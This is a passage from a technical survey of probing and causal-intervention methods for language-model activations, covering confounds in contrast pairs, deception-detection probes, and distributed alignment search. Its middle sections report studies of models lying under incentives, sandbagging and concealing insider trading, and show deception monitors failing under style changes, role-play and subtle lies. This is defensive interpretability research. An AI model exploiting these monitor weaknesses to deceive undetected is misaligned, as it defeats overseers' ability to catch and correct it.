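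Schouten and Bloem's most instructive case is COPA, a dataset of everyday cause and effect. Each item describes an event, such as a host serving dinner to his guests, and offers two continuations. The members of a pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". Contrast-consistent search scored between 51% and 68% on it, depending on the starting point, and two eigenvalues stood out. The first eigenvector was only 53% accurate, while the second was 70% accurate. When Schouten and Bloem read the pairs with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector, they saw that it tracked sentiment. The choice in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3.

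The edit changes only a digit, but the digit selects a continuation, and one continuation is often more pleasant than the other. Comparing the wording of the two members would not reveal this. However, the sentiment interpretation rests on inspecting examples, and labels were needed to show that the second direction was the useful one. The second principal component did about as well (71%), so in this case the main gain came from looking beyond the first direction.

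If the test uses labelled minimal pairs, putting all the positive members on one side and subtracting each side's mean separately removes the target before the analysis begins. Assigning the members of each pair to the two sides at random prevents this.

### Properties that flip together

One dominant eigenvalue doesn't prove that the pairs isolate one property. Suppose two properties have perpendicular directions $t$ and $u$ of equal length, and each would produce an eigenvalue of 1 on its own. The eigenvalues then depend on how often the same member of a pair is positive for both.

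| Pairs in which one member is positive for both properties | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two properties look like one, and the eigenvector is the mixture $t + u$. The hundred templates that swap "wonderful" for "awful" would pass the test for this reason, although their direction may mostly represent word identity. In the 75% row, the second eigenvalue is visible, but the eigenvectors are still $t + u$ and $t - u$, so neither matches a single property. COPA was a favourable case because sentiment and the right answer varied almost independently.

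The remedy is to add texts in which one property changes without the other, as Schouten and Bloem did in their analysis of city sentences. They crossed truth with negation, as in the earlier factorial design. The four sentences about each city form six pairs, and they used the differences from all six in one eigenproblem. On held-out cities, the first eigenvector separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated sentences that name the right country from those that name a wrong one, whether or not the sentence was negated, and the third separated affirmative sentences from negated ones.

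The second direction corresponds to the polarity-sensitive truth direction of Bürger and colleagues. Affirmative pairs alone can't separate it from truth, so with those pairs the test would detect one property, instead of the two it detects with the four-way design. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be at right angles, so the right angles between the three directions, which Schouten and Bloem emphasize, aren't evidence about the model.

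### Harder datasets

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy for methods that don't use labels, because truth is the most prominent property, the correct answers are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on them.

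For the first problem, they added irrelevant features to solutions to school mathematics problems. Adding a character who agreed with one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They also used political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Nearly every method sorted these statements by leaning, even with a prompt about whether a statement was accurate. A real dataset could easily contain political leaning, unlike "Banana".

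The calculation with $4q(1-q)$ predicts that subtracting the means removes the truth signal if the training solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Contrast-consistent search and the principal component did get much worse with only correct solutions, but with only incorrect ones they did as well as with balanced data or better. The additive model must therefore be incomplete. One possible explanation is that truth affects some activations more strongly than others, since that variation would survive the subtraction.

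A more practical test was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method trained without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons reached 0.87 in the larger model but only 0.67 in the smaller one.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues tested questions without a right answer by mixing statements of political values in with the mathematics problems. Such statements should get scores near the middle, but all the methods gave them scores almost as extreme as those for the mathematics.

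They tried two remedies, combining many unsupervised probes and adding labelled easy examples to the training. Each helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They also ran cluster normalization on some of the datasets and report that it didn't change their conclusions.

### Polarity-aware search

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) use contrast-consistent search to test whether a model's activations represent opposite statements consistently. They pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Completing each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No" gives four texts and four probabilities, $p_S^Y$, $p_S^N$, $p_H^Y$ and $p_H^N$.

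Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. The first measure, polar consistency, is half the sum of $(p_S^Y - p_H^N)^2$ and $(p_S^N - p_H^Y)^2$, with a negative sign if the "Yes" and "No" completions favour different statements. Despite its name, its ideal value is zero. The second measure is the contradiction index,

$$p_S^Y\,p_H^Y + p_S^N\,p_H^N,$$

which is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements.

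Neither measure is informative without accuracy. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a perfect polar consistency of 0 and a contradiction index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median contradiction index at layers with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41, not far below that probe's 0.5.

The most useful part of the study is a control in which Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They did this in a dataset where the two statements in each pair differ only by "not", which occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence barely predicts the label. In the larger models, the replacement changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with differences of 0.03 and 0.07 between negated and rephrased pairs. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the negation and not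 just on the sentence frame.

The result doesn't show which property the probe detects. In most of these pairs, the safe statement is probably also more accurate, less hostile and more socially acceptable. Removing "not" disrupts all of these differences at once, so a probe for any of them could produce the same result.

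## Pairs built from honest and deceptive instructions

A widely used design for detecting deception keeps the statement the same and changes the instruction before it, whereas most of the pairs so far change the statement. Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced its current form in 2025, adapting earlier work by Zou and others. Both members of a pair contain the same true fact, which the researchers insert as if the model had said it. In the system prompt, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one member, and a dishonest person doing so in the other.

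The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the tokens of the fact, and it scores a new response by averaging over that response's tokens. The training set is small. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt the design from 306 true facts, and *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) also uses 306 pairs. Even so, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests of behaviours such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in evaluations.

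### Masking the instruction and cutting the ending

The system prompt contains the label, so a probe trained on the prompt tokens would separate the classes perfectly just by detecting the word "dishonest". Researchers therefore mask the prompt and train only on the response tokens, which are the same in both members of a pair. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's pairs, this leaves 7 of 56 tokens for training.

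Natarajan and colleagues also drop the last five tokens of the response, so "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" becomes "The blue whale is the", which could still continue with "smallest". They explain that the cut stops the probe from detecting whether the statement is true, but the full statement is true in both members of the pair, so its truth cancels even without the cut. The full responses do differ in how the ending fits the instruction, because "largest" follows the honest instruction and breaks the dishonest one. A probe that saw the ending could therefore learn to associate dishonesty with a broken instruction or an unexpected word.

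Cutting a fixed length from the end of a statement doesn't always remove enough. Bajwa and Poesio cut five words, which leaves "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Cutting five tokens instead could leave "a dwarf planet" in place, because some tokenizers split "2006" into several tokens.

### One edit, repeated 306 times

After masking, the two activations can still differ because of the system prompt. The difference could represent a plan to deceive or a trace of the word "dishonest", like the digits that Merin's probes read at the end of a prompt.

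Adding more facts doesn't help separate intention from wording, because the edit is the same in every pair. The 306 pairs are therefore little more useful for this purpose than one pair. More templates didn't help with "wonderful" and "awful" for the same reason.

Natarajan and colleagues measured which design choices matter by training 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token selections. The table shows the share of variation in performance that each choice explained.

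| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Selection of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent instead of the content of the facts. But the additive model predicts the same pattern whatever the direction represents, because the facts cancel and the instruction doesn't. The last row is more revealing. One of the options was to use only the tokens of the chat template, which mark where each turn begins and ends and contain no part of the fact. If that made so little difference, the probe may not need a statement at all, which is odd for a detector of an intention to misstate something. (These shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers on Gemma, for example.)

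### Intention, instruction or role-play

At least three interpretations of the direction fit the training pairs equally well. It might represent an intention to deceive, the presence of a deceptive instruction, or role-play, meaning speaking as a character whose claims differ from the model's usual ones. Both prompts ask the model to pretend, so pretending itself cancels out, but a dishonest character is further from a chat model's normal behaviour than an honest one. The table shows whether each interpretation predicts a high score in other situations, which can distinguish between them.

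| Situation | Intention | Instruction | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt orders a lie, but the model answers correctly | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| The model lies because of an incentive, without an order | Yes | No | No |
| The model recites a false line as an actor | No | No | Yes |
| The model speaks as a sincere flat-earther | No | No | Yes |

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides evidence on the first row. Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an honest prompt and once under a prompt that asked for false answers. Unlike in the original design, the probe read the last token of the model's own response, so the text could differ between the two members of a pair.

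In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the right answer. The probe separated these from the honest examples about as well as it separated real lies. The AUROC was 0.999 for right answers and 0.998 for lies in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not the lie succeeds. A failed attempt to lie could still involve an intention to lie, so this result doesn't rule out the first reading. It also doesn't show that failed and successful lies get the same scores, because both groups can score above nearly all honest examples and still differ from each other.

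### Lies without an order to lie

The best evidence for the design comes from uninstructed lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that stated a fact, followed by a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt included an instruction to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous version, it included only an incentive, such as heavy fines for a factory if the model reported an injury. Another language model judged which spontaneous responses were deceptive.

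| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

The spontaneous test set contains no deceptive instructions, and its honest and deceptive responses come from the same kinds of scenario. A probe that detected only the instruction would score at chance on this set, so 0.893 is good evidence that instructed and spontaneous lies have something in common. The figure somewhat overstates how well probes transfer in general, because it comes from the best combination of token positions (training at the end of the prompt, testing on the response) and a favourable layer. With the same positions, transfer was at chance at layers 20 and 25.

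The two deception directions had a cosine of about 0.5 at the response tokens, compared with 0.011 for random vectors, so they overlap but also differ a good deal. Luikham suggests the asymmetry arises because spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find those also finds the obvious ones. Another possible reason is that spontaneous examples contain no instruction whose wording the probe could learn instead of deception. The asymmetry was reversed for steering, where the instructed directions generally worked better.

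Two further results limit what the shared part can be. Probes that also classified the type of deception transferred badly from instructed to spontaneous examples, identifying only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A probe trained at the end of the prompt on spontaneous examples scored only 0.530 on examples of the same kind. If "intention" means a plan that the model forms before it starts to answer, a linear probe at that position barely detected it.

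Less blatant lies are harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated a probe trained on truthful and deceptive responses rather than on instruction pairs. Its average AUROC was 0.94 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The probe separated prompted lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger. The missed lies were subtle, and one disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful response.

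Instruction-pair probes also transfer better when the test has the same structure as the training pairs. Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes in Llama-3.1-8B on 27 pairs in which the assistant gave the same answer and only the situation described in the system prompt determined whether it was deceptive. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. On 371 role-play scenarios with an honest and a deceptive answer to the same prompt, the best probe reached only 0.706. The original probe had scored 0.964 on those scenarios in the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio think model size explains the gap, which is plausible, but they didn't test a larger model.

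### Falsehoods without deceit

The last two rows of the table of readings concern false statements that aren't meant to mislead anyone. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on deceptive AI needs stronger evidence, tested the original probes on sarcasm, on statements by characters who couldn't know the truth, and on false lines that the model recited or translated. The probes often had high false-positive rates. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Both findings are evidence against the reading that the direction represents only an intention to deceive.

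von Klinski and colleagues tested sincere characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For 1,486 questions, they collected a correct answer under an ordinary assistant prompt and a false one under a character's prompt. They then placed both answers under the character's prompt, so that the prompt could no longer reveal the label. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe in the last column also comes from Goldowsky-Dill and others, who trained it on stories in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

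| Test | Instruction pairs | Role-play stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each answer under its own prompt | 0.862 | 0.941 |
| Both answers under the character's prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Correct answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.170 | 0.393 |

Most of the instruction-pair probe's success in the first row evidently came from the prompt. Its AUROC also fell in the two Gemma models tested, from 0.947 to 0.613 and from 0.915 to 0.607. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, the probe still scored 0.819 in Llama, which suggests that it doesn't struggle with every answer the model didn't write under the given prompt.

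Whether 0.438 is a failure depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when it fits the character's beliefs. If the target is instead the intention to deceive, a score near chance is arguably correct, because a sincere flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone. But a probe for intention should also score near chance when each answer has its own prompt, and this one scored 0.862. The instruction-pair probe therefore behaves neither like a detector of falsehood nor like a pure detector of intention.

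The last row of the table suggests that the probe also tracks whether the model is doing what the prompt asks. Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar case where the prompt told the model to play a company spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model told the truth, and the default probe flagged its answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

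Von Klinski and colleagues reduced this dependence by changing the training data. They started with true and false statements and added questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer to each question and labelled them by correctness, so following the instruction no longer coincided with telling the truth. The resulting probe scored 0.976 in Llama with both answers under the character's prompt, and at least 0.900 on both versions of the character test in all three models. It also scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which is less surprising because the new questions target that confound. However, this probe detects truth rather than intention, so it isn't designed to catch a misleading answer that contains only true statements.

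### Choosing the instruction

Because the instruction has a large effect, Natarajan and colleagues tried to match it to the type of deception. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, including white lies, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets.

| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Default | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
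| Best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on lies told under pressure about well-known facts, where a pair about giving convenient answers raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But Natarajan and colleagues picked the best type for each dataset after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper bound. A fairer check used one half of each dataset to choose the probe and the other half to test it. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

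They also generated test sets for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the default for 12. This is weaker support than it seems, because the prompts for these test sets told the model to show the behaviour or avoid it. A probe that detects only these instructions could score well without detecting any deception.

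The new instruction pairs are also less minimal. The honest prompt for exaggeration asks for precise facts, while the deceptive one asks the model to make things sound more impressive. The two differ in length and most of their words, which adds residue. By the same calculation as for "wonderful" and "awful", training one probe on many differently worded instruction pairs should shrink the part specific to each wording. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each pair, so their results don't test this.

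### Changes of style

Kumar tested whether the probes still work when the prompt also asks for a particular style, such as formal, poetic or sarcastic. Their average AUROC across eight styles fell from nearly 1 to 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar argues that the probes had learned stylistic differences between honest and deceptive responses, and that larger models overwrite those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

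Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one. The recovery from 0.485 may not be due to the added examples alone, because the new probe for the larger model also used a different layer. The next table separates the effects of the two changes, using the same four unseen styles.

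| Probe in the 27-billion-parameter model | Mean AUROC on unseen styles |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral training data, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Neutral training data, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral data and four styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Nearly nine tenths of the improvement came with the change of layer. Training on several styles also helped, most of all with sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. But the results don't support Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data alone caused the collapse in the large model. Both layers separated the neutral examples almost perfectly, so choosing between them requires validation data with some variation in style.

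A probe that still works when the style changes may have learned a more reliable sign of the deceptive prompt rather than of deception itself. Kumar thinks this explanation is more likely, because the original probe flagged correct answers as often as lies. Kumar also thinks that only examples of deception produced without special system prompts could settle the question.

### Monitoring for deceptive instructions

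Sometimes the goal is to detect the instruction itself. Kumar proposes using such probes as "intent monitors", which would flag a model that has been instructed to deceive even when its answer is correct. The answer may give no hint of the instruction. In Kumar's main dataset, a classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.56, while the probes scored at least 0.998. Such a monitor could be useful when a deceptive instruction is buried in a long document or phrased in a way that a keyword filter would miss.

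With this target, a trace of the instruction at the response tokens is no longer a confound, but a trace of one particular wording still is. The monitor would have to recognize deceptive instructions in wordings it hadn't seen and ignore harmless instructions, such as a request to write a villain's dialogue. Instruction pairs about honesty contain no harmless role-play, so those examples would have to come from additional training data.

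## Interchange interventions compared with correlational probes

A probe trained on labelled pairs, such as the honest and deceptive instructions, finds a direction that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that direction to produce its output. Pairs can also supervise a search for directions the model does use. To find them, researchers copy part of the activation from one member of a pair into the model's run on the other, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. This is an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching.

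The prediction comes from a causal model, a short list of hypothesized steps from the input to the output. For the city sentences, the first step could be to check whether the country matches the city, and the second to answer "Yes" if it does. The result of the first step is a variable, truth, and the hypothesis is that some part of the activation encodes it.

### One swap on the Lyon pair

Suppose a model answers "No" to "The city of Lyon is in Poland. Is this statement true?" and "Yes" to the same prompt with "France". The first prompt is the base and the second is the source. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be their activations at the full stop in some layer. For a direction $a$ of length 1, the swap replaces the base's component along $a$ with the source's:

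$$h^* = h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\,a.$$

The model then continues processing the base prompt with $h^*$ in place of $h_b$. If $a$ encodes truth and later layers use it, the answer should change to "Yes".

In a toy version, each vector has two entries. The first is +1 for true and −1 for false, and the second is +3 for France and −3 for Poland. Then $h_b = (-1, -3)$ and $h_s = (1, 3)$.

| What the swap replaces | Result |
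| --- | --- |
| Component along the truth direction (1, 0) | (1, −3) |
| Whole activation | (1, 3) |
| Component along the mean difference (2, 6) | (1, 3) |

The last two rows are the same because the difference between the two activations points exactly along the mean difference, so swapping along that direction transfers everything the edit changed.

Steering, as in the interventions by Marks and Tegmark, requires researchers to choose how far to push, whereas in a swap the source determines the distance. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, since later layers may get the information from another token, such as "Poland". Researchers repeat the swap over many bases and sources and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the causal model's output.

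### Interchange intervention training

Two methods use such swaps for training, and they differ in what they train. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, choose a part of the network in advance and change the network's weights until that part carries the variable. Let $N_\theta(b \leftarrow s)$ be the network's output on base $b$ after the chosen part takes its value from source $s$, and let $C(b \leftarrow s)$ be the causal model's output after the same swap of the variable. Interchange intervention training solves

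$$\min_\theta \sum_{b,s} \text{loss}\big(C(b \leftarrow s),\; N_\theta(b \leftarrow s)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

A small example from the paper shows why correct answers aren't enough. A network should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. It gets all four possible inputs right. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ carries the first input and $h_2$ the second. To test it, take the base (0, 1) and copy $h_1$ from the source (1, 0). The causal model now has 1 for both inputs and outputs "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update raised it to 100%.

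On a larger task, Geiger and colleagues compared this training with a probe-based alternative. Each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test data contained some combinations of digit and position that were left out of the training data. The alternative trained linear probes for the four digits along with the network, and the probes' errors changed both the network's weights and the probes' weights.

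| Training | Accuracy on test data | Interchange intervention accuracy on test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| With linear probes | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| With quadrants pasted from other images | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange intervention training with linear probes | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| Interchange intervention training without swaps between positions | 0.09% | 16.88% |

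Making the digits easier to read from the activations did not by itself improve test accuracy. The last row shows that the success of interchange training depended on swaps between positions, such as copying the part of the activations for the top right digit into the part for the bottom left. These swaps train the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. Pasting image quadrants provides much of the same information through the input and worked nearly as well here. On a language task of judging whether one sentence implies another, data augmentation also gave excellent accuracy, but interchange intervention accuracy remained very low.

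If the loss reaches zero, the causal model correctly predicts how every swap it covers affects the retrained network. This doesn't show where or whether the original network stored the variable. The method therefore suits people who want a model with a known structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, a 2025 paper, uses it for patients with type 1 diabetes.

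Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use this kind of training to explain a second model. The proxy is trained to give the same outputs as that model, and to respond to a swap of one concept as that model would respond to an edited text, such as a CEBaB review with a different opinion of the food. The proxy can then predict the effect of an edit, but its internal structure comes from its own training and may differ from the second model's.

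### Distributed alignment search

To study a model as it is, its weights have to stay fixed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, freeze the model and learn which part of the activation to swap. The part is a subspace, meaning all combinations of a few directions. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap is

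$$h^* = h_b + UU^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, solves

$$\min_U \sum_{b,s} \text{loss}\big(C(b \leftarrow s),\; N(b \leftarrow s;\, U)\big).$$

This loss is nearly the same as before, but training changes $U$ and keeps the weights fixed. When the causal model predicts that the swap will give the source's answer $y_s$, the loss for one pair is $-\log p^*(y_s)$, where $p^*$ is the model's probability after the swap.

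Earlier methods looked for a group of individual units that carried the variable. Geiger and colleagues show why that can fail, using a two-unit network whose first layer rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. Each unit then mixes both inputs, so swapping one unit gives wrong answers. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees puts each input in its own coordinate, and all the swaps then give correct answers.

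They also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". DAS found subspaces for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" with up to 100% accuracy, while groups of individual entries reached at most 73%. These accuracies come from the data used to learn the subspaces, so they may be somewhat too high.

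As a check, they ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large random network evidently has enough directions that the search can find some that happen to control the output. Language models also have large activations, so a good score on one needs to be compared with the score DAS can reach on a network that hasn't learned the task.

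The three methods support different conclusions:

| Method | What it trains | What a good result on new data shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | The probe's weights | The activation contains information that goes along with the label |
| Interchange intervention training | The model's weights | The retrained model responds to swaps as the causal model predicts |
| Distributed alignment search | The subspace | The unchanged model has a subspace in which swaps change the output as the causal model predicts |

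### CausalGym and its control tasks

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares DAS with probes and other ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Both members of a pair are grammatical, unlike in BLiMP, but they require different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

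For every layer and several token positions, each method found a direction from 400 training examples. Arora and colleagues then swapped the component along that direction in 100 other pairs. They measured the effect as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right),$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct next words for the base and the source, and $p$ and $p^*$ are the probabilities before and after the swap. Zero means no effect. With natural logarithms, a value of 3 means that the swap made the source's word about 20 times more likely relative to the base's word.

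DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to maximize the probability of the source's word, while probes are trained without using the model's output. Arora and colleagues therefore added control tasks with arbitrary output words. For example, in a task about gender, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". These words have no connection with the grammatical feature, so a direction that makes the model produce them shows only the method's ability to force an output. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The table gives averages for the largest model.

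| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but the probe was more selective in all models with at least 160 million parameters. The control task, which replaces the real output words with arbitrary ones such as "dog", is a hard test for DAS and an easy one for the other methods. A probe's direction depends only on how the texts divide into two classes, so new output words don't change it, and the probe isn't trained to make "dog" more likely. The low selectivity of DAS shows that it can force arbitrary outputs, but not that its directions for the real tasks are wrong.

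The probe also had a larger effect than the mean difference at every model size, whereas Marks and Tegmark found the reverse in LLaMA-2-13B. Part of the reason may be that *CausalGym* defines both methods on the base texts alone. The mean difference then compares texts from different pairs, so the contexts are not balanced as they would be if it used both members of each pair. The poor result for linear discriminant analysis is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a strong covariance correction helps detection and harms steering.

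An early method related to DAS did worse than the mean difference on less tidy data. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Fabien, of SaferAI, learned a gender direction in GPT-J from pairs such as "She took" and "He took", which call for "her" and "his" as the next word. Fabien trained the direction so that the output after a swap was as close as possible to the output that the swapped-in gender would give. The direction worked on harder sentences, such as "Her favorite color is" and "His favorite color is", and on French ones, although the training sentences were all English. Directions from ordinary probes mostly failed. But Fabien later added that the method worked much less well on ordinary web text with automatically swapped names and pronouns, where removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Removing the learned direction also did not consistently reduce gender bias on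 standard tests.

### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A swap can change the intended output but also transfer information about other attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with facts about 3,552 cities and four other kinds of entity. Each city has six attributes, including its country, language and continent. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt mentions Tokyo. Swapping in the part of the source representation that encodes the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

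*RAVEL* calls the success rate on the first kind of prompt Cause and on the second kind Iso, and averages the two. A swap of everything about the city changes every attribute, so its Cause score is near 1 and its Iso score is near 0. A swap that does nothing gets the opposite scores. Both average about 0.5, so only scores above 0.5 are evidence that a method has separated an attribute from the rest. A perfect score may be impossible, because the model may not store the attributes separately and because some attributes depend on others, as a city's continent depends on its country.

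The best method on Llama2-7B was a version of DAS that Huang and colleagues trained to change one attribute while preserving the others. This is the same idea as Sion's families of texts, where a probe should respond to some edits and ignore others. *RAVEL* also tests on new cities and, separately, on new prompt templates, which helps detect subspaces that fit only the training examples.

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended such comparisons to newer models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. Its tasks include about 75,000 addition and subtraction problems and a set of school science questions. Researchers can study how a model does a task only if the model can do it, and on 260 simple questions about colours, Llama-3.1 8B was right 92% of the time and GPT-2 Small 6%. DAS was the best method for finding the part of an activation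 that carries a variable. The components found by sparse autoencoders, which train without labels, did no better than the activation's individual entries.

These rankings use interchange interventions as the test, which favours methods that train on such interventions. They are the right rankings for controlling or explaining a model's output, but they are indirect evidence for detecting false statements, because none of the scores measures how well a direction classifies a new text.

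### Readable but unused

Directions found without DAS can also pass an interchange test. Merin's digit probes showed that copied tokens leave traces at the end of a prompt, and Merin also tested when a model uses such traces. Qwen2.5-7B was given a city and had to name the capital of that city's country. The model needs the country to find the capital, but the country's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

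Merin averaged the activations for each of 25 countries. These averages span a 24-dimensional subspace, so the method extends difference-in-means to more than two classes. Merin removed the directions that encode the city's name and then swapped what was left between prompts about cities in different countries. Merin repeated the swap after layers 8, 12 and 16 to stop later layers from restoring the original country, and calls this a clamp. The table shows how often the answer changed to the other country's capital in 1,038 pairs.

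| | Last token of the city's name | Last token of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of reading the country | 0.94–0.96 from layer 8 | 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 |
| Swap of the whole activation | 85% | 0% |
| Swap of the country subspace | 79% | 0% |
| Swap of the city-name subspace | 0% | 0% |
| Swap of a random subspace | 0% | 0% |

A probe would do well in both places, so its accuracy would not show that the model uses the country in only one of them. Swapping the last token's whole activation had no effect up to layer 20, but at layer 24 it changed the answer every time, presumably because the activation by then contained the capital.

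Swapping the subspace at the city's name had nearly as much effect as swapping the whole activation. Directions computed from class averages can therefore have strong effects if they come from the right position. Interventions were needed to choose that position because the probes were about equally accurate at both tokens.

Merin also tried clamps on arithmetic where the model certainly uses the value. Swapping an intermediate result's directions just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote that result made it write the other problem's value in 61% of pairs. Swapping them at the digit it had just written changed the final result, four tokens later, in 81%. Merin points out that both successes are close to guaranteed, because the value is the next token or the current one. The two-hop test is more informative because the model never writes the country.

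### Dormant directions

A successful swap can also mislead. Makelov and others argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that swapping a subspace can change the output in the predicted way even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. This can happen when the subspace combines a direction that varies with the property but doesn't affect the output with a "dormant" direction, which affects the output but doesn't vary with the property on ordinary inputs.

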